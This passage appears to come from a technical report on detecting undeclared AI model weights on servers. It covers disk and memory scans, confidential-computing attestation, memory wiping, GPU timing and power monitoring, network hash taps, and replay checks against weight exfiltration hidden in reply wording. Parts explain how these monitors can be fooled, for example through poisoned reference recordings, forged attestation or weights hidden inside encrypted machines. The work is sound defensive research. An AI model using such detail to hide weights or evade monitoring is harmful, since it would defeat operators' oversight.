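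Strider GhostBuster, a tool that Microsoft researchers described in 2005, used this method on Windows. It could compare the ordinary file list with one it built by reading the disk's own index while the computer was running. This was convenient, but both lists depended on the running kernel. The tool could also restart the computer from a clean disc and build the second list from there, which removed the suspect kernel from one side of the comparison. The researchers found files hidden by real rootkits, Trojans and keystroke loggers. Those programs were tiny compared with a set of model weights, so the test demonstrated the method but not its use on an AI server.

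GhostBuster's approach doesn't require a list of known malware, because the attempt to hide a file is what gives it away. For the same reason, it won't flag an undeclared file that nobody has tried to hide. Server B's weights could sit in an ordinary folder under a dull name and appear in both lists. A verifier making the absence claim therefore needs a declared inventory as well:

| In the declared inventory? | In the running system's list? | In the clean list? | What the verifier can conclude |
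|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The file is where it should be, but its contents need a hash check |
| No | Yes | Yes | The file is undeclared but not hidden |
| No | No | Yes | The file is undeclared, and something may be hiding it |
| No | No | No | No such file was visible on the disks examined |

The last row doesn't rule out weights in memory, in network storage, in a drive's reserved areas or disguised inside a declared file.

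Files that change between the two scans cause false alarms. If a server creates 50 files a second and the scans are five minutes apart, the lists could differ by 15,000 files with no intruder involved. Adding up the sizes of the unmatched files helps distinguish these files from hidden weights. If the 15,000 files average 100 KB, they total 1.5 GB, and an unmatched 119 GB would be obvious. The total is a better guide than the size of the largest file because model weights are often split across many files.

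Comparing names and sizes takes much less work than checking contents. Hashing everything on server B's 30.72 TB of disks would take about 1 hour and 40 minutes at an assumed combined speed of 5 GB/s. The verifier could compare the lists first and then hash only the large files, but would have to accept that the smaller files might contain unchecked data up to some limit.

Network storage can provide the clean list without a restart. Bolted's servers use network volumes instead of local disks. An operator with this arrangement could take a snapshot of a volume and list its files from another machine, using the decryption key if the volume is encrypted. A compromised kernel on the server couldn't alter that list. Someone would still have to check that the server isn't using any local drives.

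### Looking in from the hypervisor

On a virtual machine, the hypervisor can supply the second view while the guest keeps running, a technique called virtual machine introspection. Livewire, a Stanford prototype from 2003, read a guest's memory from outside and worked out which processes were running. One of its checks compared these with the processes that the guest's own tools reported, which would reveal a process missing from the guest's list.

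Inspecting a guest from the hypervisor is difficult because the hypervisor can read only bytes, not files and processes. To interpret the bytes, the inspection software needs the layout of the data structures in that version of the guest's kernel, which a kernel update may change. An intruder who controls the kernel can also alter these structures. Reading the guest's virtual disk is easier because the file system has to keep a usable record of where each file is.

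Introspection could reveal a hidden model through a weight file on the virtual disk, an unlisted process, or a large block of memory that belongs to no declared program. The hypervisor could also hash parts of memory and compare the hashes with those of the approved weights. A mismatch wouldn't prove that the memory held a different model, because a runtime may rearrange or convert weights when it loads them.

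GPU memory is a bigger obstacle. Cloud providers often give a virtual machine direct control of a GPU for speed, which leaves the hypervisor with no simple way to read the GPU's memory. A copy of the weights might be visible in ordinary memory during loading, but the runtime can discard it once the weights are on the GPU. A hypervisor that scans memory after that would have only indirect signs, such as traffic to the GPU.

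Introspection is most useful to an operator who controls the hypervisor, since a customer renting a virtual machine has to rely on what the provider reports. If an intruder controls the hypervisor, the guest's list and the outside list may agree even though both are false.

Gedela and Yaswanth note that researchers have long treated load-time measurement and inspection of running memory as complementary. On an AI server, IMA with a broad policy could keep a lasting record of the first time a program opened an undeclared file, while introspection or a clean disk scan could check whether the kernel had left anything out. The experiments with Keylime, Bolted and TPM-Attest used scripts, programs and system updates, so they did not measure the detection rate for a weight file of 100 GB or more on a busy server.

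## Confidential computing: proof of which model runs, and secrecy from the operator

Virtual machine introspection needs a hypervisor that can read its guests' memory, which a confidential virtual machine prevents. A confidential virtual machine is a trusted execution environment (TEE) that covers a whole virtual machine. The main versions are Intel's TDX, AMD's SEV-SNP and Arm's CCA. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version, explains that the hypervisor still schedules the guest and handles its input and output, but never has the keys that encrypt the guest's memory.

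The processor can also sign a report of what it started inside the protected area. This makes confidential computing one of the better ways to prove that an approved model is present. It is much less helpful for proving that no unapproved model is present, because the encryption would hide an unapproved model just as well as an approved one.

### A joint report from the processor and the GPU

Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL*M*, describe how an Intel processor produces its half of the report:

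1. The hypervisor picks a virtual machine image and asks the TDX module, Intel software that the hypervisor cannot alter, to start it.
2. The TDX module measures the image before launch.
3. When someone later requests evidence, the guest can add data of its own. The processor combines this with the measurements of the image and the TDX module, and protects the result with a message authentication code.
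4. A separate protected program, the quoting enclave, checks the code and signs the report with a key that never leaves it.

The hypervisor passes the report between these steps, so it can block the report. If the hypervisor changes anything, the code or the signature no longer matches.

An NVIDIA H100 in confidential mode produces the other half of the joint report, which covers the GPU's boot code, firmware and settings. At start-up, the guest and the GPU agree on session keys that tie their later traffic to that GPU. Intel considers a joint report more secure than a GPU report alone, because the GPU depends on the processor's TEE to manage the data it receives. A GPU report alone doesn't show what software is sending work to the GPU.

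The verifier should read the GPU's mode from the signed report rather than ask the host, because the host controls the setting. According to NVIDIA, the hypervisor's side of the machine turns confidential mode on and off, and a development mode follows the same workflow with the protections disabled. Outsiders have had trouble checking how this works because NVIDIA has not published full specifications, so *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) had to piece the design together from experiments and scattered documents.

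### Releasing the key to the weights

A failed attestation on an ordinary server raises an alarm, but the server may go on running. Attested key release has a more immediate effect, since a machine that fails never gets usable weights. In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the model provider encrypts the weights and sets the conditions for releasing the key. After the operator launches the confidential virtual machine, the exchange runs as follows:

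1. The verifier sends a new nonce.
2. The guest collects evidence from the processor, the GPU and its own software, all tied to that nonce.
3. The verifier compares the evidence with its reference values. It rejects old evidence, unexpected firmware or guest software, disabled security features and GPUs in an unapproved state.
4. A key service checks who is asking and what the verifier concluded, then sends the key over a secure channel.
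5. The guest decrypts the weights inside protected memory and starts answering requests.

The key service can also log each key release, which would give an investigator a list of the environments that received the approved weights. Most operators don't have such a list today. It wouldn't reveal a second model whose weights arrived unencrypted or encrypted with someone else's key, because using those weights doesn't require a key from this service.

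In September 2026, the confidential computing company OPAQUE proposed an open standard for such exchanges, the Weight Custody Manifest. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes it as a developer preview with a specification, a software kit and a public suite of 91 tests. A model's builder signs the conditions for decryption and can withdraw access if those conditions change. Withdrawing access doesn't erase weights that a guest has already decrypted, so someone would also have to shut down the guest or clear its memory.

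OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an H100 and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers. The public tests, however, use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of the GPU, so a pass shows that the protocol's logic works, not that any real machine is protected. The public demonstration runs the key broker and the workload in a single ordinary program with a placeholder key. An operator who wants evidence about hardware has to run a separate test on the machines it plans to use.

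Help Net Security also points out that a valid signature doesn't show whether the signing key is authorised or was extracted from the hardware by an attacker. In 2025, attacks such as Battering RAM and TEE.fail broke protections on Intel and AMD processors using a device fitted to the memory bus. Fitting the device takes physical access, and vendors generally treat physical attacks as outside the scope of their designs. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) shows that an attacker who controls only the host's software and firmware can forge attestation reports on AMD's first SEV-SNP processors. AMD acknowledged the first of the two flaws involved and issued a security brief.

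The second attack matters more here because it needs no more access than an intruder with control of the firmware may already have. A verifier who suspects a compromise that deep shouldn't rely on reports from those processors, even if the reports list up-to-date firmware.

### What the joint report leaves out

| Question | Does the joint report answer it? |
|---|---|
| Which image did the virtual machine start from? | Yes |
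| Which firmware and protection settings do the processor and GPU have? | Yes |
| Which weights did the guest load after launch? | Only if something ties them to the report |
| What has the guest done since launch? | Only as far as its measured software limits it |
| What else is on the host? | No |
| What is on other machines? | No |

The fifth row is easy to overlook. Suppose a host has eight GPUs and one approved confidential virtual machine that uses six of them. The machine's report can be completely accurate and still omit the other two GPUs and the disks and memory outside the machine. Those parts of the host may be undocumented.

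An intruder can still compromise an approved environment after launch. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists vulnerable inference software among the risks that its design does not cover, along with a malicious image from the model provider and a compromised administrator of the key service. To reduce the number of ways in, the operator can follow NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*, which specifies a minimal guest with remote login disabled and no administrator shell, and requires the image's hash to be on the verifier's register before the guest can receive a production key. But the inference server must accept requests from outside, and if an intruder gets in through a flaw in it, the launch measurement does not change.

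If the runtime and the current key in Schneier and Kelsey's logging scheme were both inside a confidential virtual machine, an intruder in the hypervisor could delete or withhold serving log entries but couldn't forge them. An intruder inside the virtual machine could still forge them.

### PAL*M: tying answers to weights

The weights usually reach the guest after the launch measurement, so they need their own link to the report. PAL*M uses the space that the processor leaves for the guest's data. For a single prompt, software inside the guest records

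h(q), h(M), h(M_tok), h(r) and the GPU's report

where h is a hash function, q is the prompt, M is the model, M_tok is the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) and r is the reply. For a conversation, it adds a hash of the exchange so far. The guest submits these values with the name of the operation and the requester's challenge, and Intel's hardware signs the result. A verifier with the approved model's hash can then confirm that this model produced this reply. PAL*M hashes its inputs only after they are in protected memory, so a malicious disk can't swap them between hashing and use, as it can with IMA.

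Chantasantitam and colleagues tested the system on an Intel server with one H100. They timed a single prompt and a session of 50 prompts:

| Model | One prompt, without and with PAL*M | 50 prompts, without and with PAL*M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.5 s and 43.3 s | 227.0 s and 256.2 s |
| Gemma-3-4B | 22.1 s and 40.6 s | 471.2 s and 489.7 s |
| Phi-4-Mini | 13.4 s and 29.9 s | 232.7 s and 249.4 s |

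The paper reports overhead as a share of total time, at 46 to 66 per cent for one prompt and 3.8 to 11.4 per cent for a session, which makes the overhead look smaller than it is. Compared with the time without PAL*M, a single prompt to Llama took three times as long, and the session took about 13 per cent longer. The abstract's "<11%" for common operations is slightly below the paper's figure for the Llama session on either basis.

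Nearly all the extra time is spent hashing the weights, which the software does once whether the proof covers a single prompt or a whole session. Producing the signed reports takes about a second. Hashing Llama-3.1-8B, which is about 16 GB, took 27 seconds, or roughly 0.6 GB/s. At that speed, a 119 GB model would take more than three minutes and the 810 GB version of Llama 3.1 405B about 23 minutes. For models of that size, a proof for every prompt would be impractical, but one hash per long session might be acceptable.

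The experiment doesn't show whether PAL*M would work at that scale. The largest model used for its inference proofs had 8 billion parameters, and the design assumes that the weights fit in the GPU's memory. The comparison also leaves out any slowdown from confidential mode, since both measurements come from a confidential virtual machine. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* claims 98 per cent of normal performance in that mode, but this is the vendor's own figure.

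Operators often convert an approved model to lower precision, which produces a file whose hash matches nothing the publisher released. PAL*M can also certify that the smaller file was made from the original by a named method, so the verifier can accept the converted weights without trusting the operator's word. For Llama-3.1-8B, the proof accounted for 4.8 per cent of the conversion time.

PAL*M is less useful for checking that the serving log is complete, because it covers only the operations for which someone requested a proof. That check still requires an independent list of requests, such as a gateway's.

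The design also assumes that an intruder controls the host but has not broken into the guest. Chantasantitam and colleagues checked the protocol with a formal verification tool under that assumption, treating the guest and its GPU as a single trusted unit. If an intruder took over the guest, the hash in the report would no longer be good evidence of which weights the GPU used.

### Modelwrap: checking every read

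Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells confidential inference, describes a different approach called Modelwrap, which it uses in its own service. Modelwrap puts the weights on a verified read-only volume of the kind described earlier and puts the root hash in the kernel's start-up settings. The launch measurement includes those settings, so the report commits the guest to a set of weights before the guest reads any of them. The kernel then checks every read against the root hash.

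Anyone can check a public model by downloading the same version, rebuilding the volume and comparing root hashes. Customers of a private model can't see or identify the weights, but they can confirm that the weights haven't changed since the last report.

In Tinfoil's tests, which no outside group appears to have repeated, the checks slowed the server mainly at start-up. The hashes add about 0.8 per cent to the size of the volume. Packaging a 554 GB model took 13 minutes and 25 seconds, but that happens only once. Reading the weights from a fast disk took about 80 per cent longer with the checks. If that applied to all of a 20-minute start-up, it would take 36 minutes. Once the weights are in GPU memory, the checks no longer affect speed, but Modelwrap also would not detect a later change to that memory.

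Tinfoil says the system "cannot read bytes that don't match the committed hash". This is true of the volume that holds the weights. As with the allowlists discussed earlier, a verifier can rule out weights loaded from the network or from writable storage only by examining the rest of the guest's measured software and assuming that nobody has compromised the kernel since launch.

Modelwrap and PAL*M would work well together, because Modelwrap limits which weights the approved environment can load from its volume and PAL*M can link a particular reply to those weights. Neither provides evidence about a second environment on the same host.

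### When the protected environment is the suspect

Suppose server B's 119 GB of undeclared weights are now in a second confidential virtual machine, which nobody approved. The operator scans the host's memory from the hypervisor and gets encrypted data, and the disk volume is encrypted too. Copying the live memory before switching the server off, normally a sensible precaution, would preserve nothing readable.

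Commercial services advertise the same protections that defeat the operator here. Cohere's *Security Model*, which describes the company's encrypted inference service, states that neither its own operators and support staff nor the cloud provider can read customers' prompts or replies. This is what an honest customer wants, but an operator who rents out confidential machines cannot tell from the encrypted memory whether it belongs to such a customer or to an intruder.

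Confidential computing also limits GPU measurements. Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain that a GPU with native protection turns off its debugging and measurement features during the computation because they could leak data. These include the performance counters that might otherwise help with compute accounting.

The operator can still see that the second machine exists and roughly how large it is, because the hypervisor has to give it processor time, memory and a GPU. Cohere says its design doesn't fully hide the timing and size of traffic. The operator can also stop the machine. But if the intruder controls the hypervisor, the operator can't trust its list of virtual machines and needs measurements from outside the host.

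Secrecy also changes what an investigator can demand. The forum post *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* describes two advantages of such systems: the provider cannot read users' queries, and a subpoena cannot compel the provider to produce them. An investigator may get more from the customer. In NVIDIA's division of responsibilities, the business that owns the data decides which logs to keep, so it may have records that the hardware operator does not.

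*RealmEye* (Qu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to restore inspection of confidential machines, because the isolation that protects them from the cloud provider also hides any rootkit inside them. It adds inspection software to the Realm Management Monitor, a small trusted layer between the hypervisor and the protected guests in Arm's design. The software can pause a guest, read its memory and send encrypted results to the guest's owner. In one mode it sets the scan times itself, so that a compromised hypervisor can't warn a rootkit to remove its traces before a scan.

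RealmEye detected both hiding methods tested with Diamorphine, a real rootkit. The tests ran on Arm's simulation platform and covered hidden processes and altered kernel tables, not model weights. Qu and colleagues also describe 00SEVen, an earlier system for AMD processors that runs its inspection software inside the guest at a higher privilege level than the guest's kernel.

Both systems help an owner find an intruder in an approved machine. They would not help the operator with server B's second machine, because RealmEye reports to the owner, who in this case is the intruder. The trusted layer could in principle also report to an agreed inspector, but users would then have to trust the inspector with access to their prompts, which they were paying to avoid.

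### Refusing to run unapproved environments

The operator can keep a list of approved measurements and have the host refuse to run anything else. Nobody then needs to read an unapproved environment, because it can't start. This is a good rule, but its value depends on who enforces it.

| Who refuses | What they can refuse | What the refusal doesn't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Key service | The key to the approved weights | Running a model whose weights need no key from the service |
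| User's device or gateway | To send requests | Work that comes from somewhere else |
| Hypervisor | To start a machine or assign it a GPU | Anything, once an intruder controls the hypervisor |
| Trusted layer below the hypervisor | To start an unlisted protected machine, if its maker adds this feature | Work outside any TEE |

The key service and the user's device are the easiest to set up, and existing products use both. Cohere's customers, for instance, can have their software check the attestation before it sends any data. These refusals protect the approved model and the users' prompts, but they don't affect an undeclared model that serves different users.

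The hypervisor is the natural place to block all unapproved virtual machines because it starts every virtual machine and assigns the GPUs. But confidential computing exists largely because customers don't want to trust the hypervisor, and an intruder who takes control of it can turn off the block. Measured boot would show that the host started with the right hypervisor and list of approved virtual machines, but as usual, this evidence wouldn't reveal changes made after start-up.

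The remaining option is the trusted layer beneath. In Intel's process, as Chantasantitam and colleagues describe it, the TDX module measures the image that the hypervisor supplies and records the result. A verifier can then detect a bad image from the machine's report. This works when the machine needs something from the verifier, such as a key. A machine that needs nothing from the verifier can run without requesting a report, and the verifier may never learn that it exists. To support a claim that no unlisted image is running, the layer would have to compare each image with the operator's list before launch and refuse to start any that don't match. The list would also have to be protected from changes by an intruder in the hypervisor.

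Even then, someone could run an undeclared model outside any TEE, in an ordinary virtual machine or directly on the host, but the operator can inspect ordinary memory. The operator could therefore adopt a stricter rule that every part of the host must either belong to an approved protected environment or remain readable. On the host with eight GPUs, the verifier would request signed reports from the six in the approved machine and check the other two by filling their memory or confirming that they are idle. Any GPU that falls into neither group would be a reason to investigate, whatever it is doing.

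The stricter rule has a commercial drawback. Cloud providers sell confidential machines partly so that customers can run software the provider has never seen, and an approved list would require customers to register each image in advance. That is a fairly small burden for a server that runs only one company's models, but it could be prohibitive for a public cloud with thousands of customers.

### What outsiders can check at Apple and in RAND's design

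Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop, and it relies on the user's device to refuse unverified servers. Apple publishes the software images for its servers and records their measurements in a public, append-only log. A device encrypts its request only for servers whose attested measurements appear in that log. An outside researcher can download an image, study it and confirm that its measurement is in the log. This is unusually good evidence about the software that handles users' requests, but it doesn't cover every server in Apple's data centres, because a server that never receives a request from such a device never has to prove to one what software it runs.

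RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a design for whole buildings that protect models from the most capable states. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts, connected by data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction, and by mathematically verified communication protocols. The software is fixed, connectivity is limited, and few people can enter. RAND recommends such sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and says operators could build them now with proven technology. It recommends detailed design and prototyping next, so there are no results yet from a working site.

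RAND's design would make the absence claim easier to examine. Fixed software gives an inspector a stable reference, and having only a few one-way links leaves fewer routes for weights to arrive by. The direction of each link matters, because a diode that stops weights from leaving may still let new ones in. Someone would have to go inside to check the direction and count the drives and GPUs. A member of the public could not do this, and the access restrictions that protect the weights would also limit who could inspect the site.

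## Experiments with measurements the host does not control

On the host with eight GPUs, an operator who follows the stricter rule has to show that the two GPUs outside the approved environment are empty or idle, without relying on the host's own reports. Several research groups have tested or designed measurements that might answer such questions from outside the host. Undeclared weights can be stored on a host, in use on its GPUs or being sent out over its network, and no single measurement covers all three.

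### Wiping memory on real hardware

A proof of secure erasure removes stored weights from every disk and memory it fills. Amodo Design, an engineering company, tested Bursuc and colleagues' seed-based protocol on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, with 2 GB of memory and a solid-state drive. The team removed much of the operating system, including the display drivers, and built the erasing program into the kernel. The program filled the drive and more than 1,900 MB of the memory.

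That left up to about 100 MB, or 5 per cent of the memory, that the program could not wipe. At half a byte per parameter, this could hold a 200-million-parameter model, which is tiny by current standards. In early attempts, the program often took memory that the operating system needed, and the system stopped the program or crashed. A server also needs GPU drivers, so the figure of less than 1 GiB for a large machine is still an expectation.

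On larger machines, calculating the data takes longer than storing it in memory. The protocol computes many more labels than it keeps, because a cheating host could quickly recompute the early ones. To fill 130 GiB from a single graph, Amodo Design needed about 4.4 billion usable labels but would have had to compute 9.1 trillion. At the speed it measured on a 32-core server processor, this would take

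9.1 × 10^12 hashes / 40.9 × 10^6 hashes per second ≈ 222,000 seconds, or about 62 hours

Dividing the memory among many smaller graphs reduces the work. Recomputing a missing label must still take longer than the time limit, so for host memory the team chose graphs in which recomputing a label takes at least 65,536 hashes. The team also used different hash functions for host memory and GPU memory, each suited to its processor, to make it hard for a GPU to regenerate blocks missing from host memory.

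Amodo Design estimates that wiping all the memory in one compute tray of Nvidia's GB200 system would take 43 minutes. The company extrapolated this figure from tests on the server processor and an Nvidia H200 GPU, and had to correct its first results because they left out part of the security requirement.

Disks are much slower. Amodo Design's 1 TB test drive had an advertised write speed of 4,000 MB/s, but it slowed sharply after about 12 GiB and averaged 160 MiB/s. Filling it took about 1 hour and 35 minutes, and the company estimates that 15 TB could take more than 24 hours. At the same speed, filling server B's 30.72 TB would take about 51 hours one drive at a time, or 6.4 hours with eight drives writing at once, compared with 41 minutes in the earlier best case. Drives made for data centres may hold their speed better, but an operator should measure this before promising customers a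 short interruption.

These tests measure how fast an honest machine can fill its memory. Amodo Design had not yet calculated how long the challenges would take, and it reports no trial with a machine set up to keep hidden data in memory. The claim that a cheating host would fail therefore still depends on the mathematical proof.

A one-millisecond limit also can't rule out help from a nearby server. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that a server reads its own memory in 70 to 200 nanoseconds but needs one or two microseconds to fetch data from a neighbour over a fast link. A probe beside the server might detect the difference. As far as the paper's author knows, nobody has demonstrated this, so disconnecting the cables is safer.

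### Checking whether a GPU's memory is full

A full wipe interrupts service, so it can't show what a GPU is doing during normal operation. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of hidden work that a verifier could measure while the GPU keeps running. They assumed that both the host and the GPU's firmware might report false information.

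The memory test first places a large block of random data in the GPU's memory. At random times, up to two minutes apart, the verifier sends a new number, and the GPU must compute a hash that depends on both the number and the block. If the host has moved the block to ordinary memory to make room for something else, the GPU has to fetch the data over a slower connection, so the answer arrives late.

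On an H100 with a 60 GB block, answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the block was in ordinary memory, and the two sets of times were easy to tell apart. The researchers then ran language models of different sizes alongside the block. Qwen2.5-72B did not fit, so part of the block spilled into ordinary memory and caused a clear delay. Smaller models fitted in the remaining space and caused less delay.

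The test therefore limits the size of a hidden model. An H100 usually has 80 GB of memory, so a 60 GB block leaves 20 GB, enough for 40 billion parameters at half a byte each. Server B's undeclared model takes up 29.8 GB at that precision, so it would not fit beside the block on one GPU but could fit across two.

For a GPU that should be empty, the verifier can use a bigger block. A GPU that serves an approved model is harder to check, because the runtime would have to shrink its cache to make room for the block and would therefore serve fewer users at once.

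A small displacement could also be hard to notice. If the delay shrinks in proportion to the amount of data moved, displacing 6 GB would add only about 35 milliseconds, which ordinary network variation might hide. Monfared and colleagues set no alarm threshold and report no rates of false alarms or missed cases. Their method can identify a GPU's model but not the individual GPU. They accept that an identical GPU elsewhere could answer, but for an investigator this means a correct and prompt answer may come from the wrong machine.

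The same study tested using puzzles to measure how busy a GPU is. The verifier sends a calculation and times the answer, which takes longer if the GPU is also doing other work. On an older T4 GPU, a 7-billion-parameter model delayed the answers more than a 1.1-billion-parameter one did. Monfared and colleagues used different calculations to load different parts of the chip, including the units that perform most of the computation in language models.

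A slow answer shows that the GPU is busy, but not which model is using it. On a server with an approved model, a burst of ordinary requests could cause the same delay as a hidden model. The puzzles also use a lot of power and slow down the approved model, whereas the memory test had a negligible effect on speed. Both methods apply only to weights in use and would not detect a file on disk.

### Listening to a GPU's power supply

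The host still has to answer Monfared and colleagues' challenges. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes an experiment in which the host doesn't have to answer anything. Kimpson clamped a sensor around a cable that supplies power to an H200 GPU. The sensor measures changes in the current about 200,000 times a second. Software on the host can change what the GPU does, but it can't alter the sensor's recordings.

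Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from a small language model with 168 million parameters. Answering requests and sitting idle were permitted, and training a model was forbidden. The detector learned only from recordings of permitted work and raised an alarm when the current looked different. This is sensible because nobody can collect examples of every way of disguising training. According to Kimpson, earlier detectors that learned from examples of training reached 97 or 98 per cent accuracy, but detection fell as low as 43 per cent for one disguise missing from those examples.

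Kimpson's detector examined the recordings in five-second windows. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the windows that contained training, including training that five strategies were meant to disguise. On a separate test day, it ran continuously and found all 188 short bursts of training hidden among ordinary requests, with a median delay of three seconds.

The detector raised one false alarm during 8.8 hours of permitted work that day, but the GPU was busy for only about 29 minutes of that time. It raised none in those 29 minutes, though with so little data the true rate on a busy GPU could still be as high as six an hour. An operator with hundreds of busy GPUs would need a much longer test.

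The experiment permitted answering requests, so it does not show that the method can detect a second model answering requests. The method might sometimes do so, because the detector can react to unfamiliar inference as well as to training. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of the reference recordings, the detector flagged every window of prompt reading. But a hidden model with the same architecture as the approved one would do nearly the same arithmetic with different numbers, so its current might look much the same, though nobody has tested this.

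The two spare GPUs are easier to monitor because any work on them would be undeclared. A detector trained only on a model generating replies flagged 99.97 per cent of idle time, which suggests that idling and generating are easy to distinguish. A current sensor could therefore provide the independent measure of idle time that compute accounting needs.

### When the reference recording is wrong

Kimpson's detector needs two sets of reference recordings. One teaches it what permitted work looks like, and the other sets the level at which it raises an alarm. Mistakes in them had very different effects:

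| Work in the first set | Work in the second set | Hidden training | Alarms on permitted work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating replies, reading prompts, idling | Generating replies, idling | Found all 188 bursts | One |
| Generating replies | Generating replies | 164 of 188 bursts began with the alarm already on | Almost constant when idle |
| Generating replies | Generating replies, idling | Missed all 188 bursts | None |

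The mistake in the second row would be obvious within minutes. The one in the third row is more dangerous because the monitor appears to work but detects nothing. This detector had not been trained on idling, so it scored idling as highly abnormal, which raised the alarm threshold above the scores for hidden training.

Contaminated recordings have a similar effect. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 that set the alarm level, the detector missed every window of the run that most resembled permitted work, and it still raised no alarms on permitted work. This is the method's main weakness on a host that may already be compromised. If an undeclared model is running when the operator makes the reference recordings, the detector may learn to treat it as normal, just as a Keylime policy built from a running machine would approve weights that were already there.

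The operator should therefore make the recordings on a host whose state it has just established, for instance after a wipe and a clean installation. One session isn't enough, because in a rough check, a reference recorded over a few minutes of one run flagged 29 per cent of the same kind of work on other days. The operator should also run known forbidden work periodically to check that the alarm goes off. This would expose the monitor in the third row, which flagged only 0.17 per cent of openly run training, but not the contaminated one, which still flagged over 99 per cent of open training while missing the disguised run. The test work therefore has to resemble the hidden work the operator is worried about.

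Kimpson's results come from one GPU and one small model, and the disguises were not adapted to the detector. A company that serves dozens of models would have to record all of them, and the study doesn't show how well the method would work with that many.

### Network taps that record only hashes

Current sensors can't identify a model or count its requests. Network traffic has more detail, but an outside verifier who could read all of it would also see customers' conversations. Two designs would avoid this by giving the verifier only hashes of the traffic, but neither exists as working hardware.

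In the MIRI working paper, the taps sit between a group of AI servers and the outside world, and hash the data in batches without interpreting it. The verifier later picks some hashes at random, and the operator must supply the matching data to an isolated computer on the site. This computer rebuilds the requests and replies, runs the declared model on them again and reports whether the results agree. An operator that can't produce data matching a hash fails the check.

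If a second runtime answered outside users over a tapped connection, its replies would be in the hashed data even though they were missing from the serving log. The operator would have to explain them by naming a model that produces the same replies.

But much of the traffic has nothing to do with requests. It includes file transfers, administrators' sessions and messages that coordinate the servers. The MIRI paper leaves open how much of the outgoing traffic an operator could realistically explain. The taps would also miss weights moving between servers inside the group and requests that begin and end there.

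*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes the tap in more detail. The device overwrites optional fields in each packet's header, where someone could hide data, and sends packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing carries less information. A passive glass splitter gives the operator a copy of everything sent to the verifier, so the operator can confirm that it contains only hashes.

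The team simulated the device in software at about 39 megabits per second. A typical connection at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second, roughly 2,500 times as much. The researchers say other groups have built parts of the device at full speed, and they expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The design still needs practical tests, including attempts to defeat it.

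The operator's storage costs depend on the traffic. Cankaya and colleagues assume 2,000 tokens per second from each GPU and about 200 bytes of packaging around each token. For a host with eight GPUs, this comes to

8 × 2,000 × 200 bytes = 3.2 MB per second, or about 276 GB a day

An operator investigating its own server needs a much simpler setup than two rival states would. It can record the traffic at its own switch, read the parts it is entitled to read, and skip the hashes. Commercial equipment for this already exists. According to the MIRI paper, Deutsche Börse used 60 devices to capture and timestamp traffic on its exchange network in Frankfurt.

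Both designs detect outgoing weights better than incoming ones. Cankaya and colleagues place no limit on hidden incoming data, because users' prompts and uploads can contain almost anything. An investigator could still ask for the data behind a large incoming transfer, but the design would not stop the transfer. The design also assumes that guards and inspections have ruled out every other connection, including radio.

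### Running the same request on a trusted machine

Even with a perfect tap, a compromised runtime could hide pieces of the weights in the wording of normal replies. A verifier can check for this by running the same request on a machine it trusts and comparing the answers word for word. This comparison also tests whether the approved model wrote the reply.

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the runtime picks one using numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. With the same weights, prompt, settings and seed, a second run should pick the same tokens. But GPUs may add the same numbers in a different order when they are busy, which changes the rounding, so the runtime sometimes picks the other of two almost equally likely tokens.

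In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025, revised March 2026), Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues estimate how likely each token would be in an honest run with the recorded seed. The verifier flags tokens that rounding is unlikely to explain. Because it already has the full reply, it can process all the tokens in one pass, which is typically 3 to 10 times faster than generating them one by one. It needs to check only a random sample of replies, as long as the intruder can't predict which ones.

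For the 30-billion-parameter model Qwen3-30B-A3B, the researchers report that an intruder could use less than 0.5 per cent of the replies' capacity to carry hidden data without being detected. If a server sends out as much data in a day as its model contains, stealing the model this way would take more than 200 days instead of one. The paper gives the corresponding false-positive rate as 1 per cent in the abstract but 0.01 per cent in the list of results.

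Cankaya and colleagues translate the limit into about 0.1 bits per token. For a data centre with 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, that is 40 megabits per second, enough to leak a 1 TB model in less than three days. A single host with eight GPUs could leak only 1,600 bits per second. At that rate, server B's 119 GB file would take

119 × 10^9 × 8 bits / 1,600 bits per second ≈ 595 million seconds, or about 19 years

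The compressed 8.6 GB version would take about 16 months. Replay is therefore a strong defence against slow theft from one server, but much weaker if an intruder controls a whole data centre. Cankaya and colleagues say that better software could lower the limit further, since some runtimes can already produce identical results on identical hardware under fixed conditions.

Replay can also detect a runtime that secretly uses a different model. Rinberg and colleagues cite a related study in which this kind of comparison reliably detected a 4-bit compressed version of a model from 300 tokens of output. An entirely different model should be easier to detect. If 1 per cent of replies came from another model and the test caught every one it checked, checking 459 random replies would give a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one.

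All of this depends on a trustworthy record of prompts, replies and seeds. Rinberg and colleagues keep that record on the separate server that passes requests to the host and assume that nobody can alter it.

### Adding up weak evidence without false alarms

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, a workshop paper by Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr from October 2026, compared honest runs of four models. Only 0.4 to 1.75 per cent of tokens differed, but between 41 and 87 per cent of replies contained at least one difference. An alarm that goes off at a single suspicious token will therefore eventually go off on an honest server.

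Their method collects evidence over many replies. It begins with a score of 1. After each reply, it multiplies the score by

1 + λ × (A − q)

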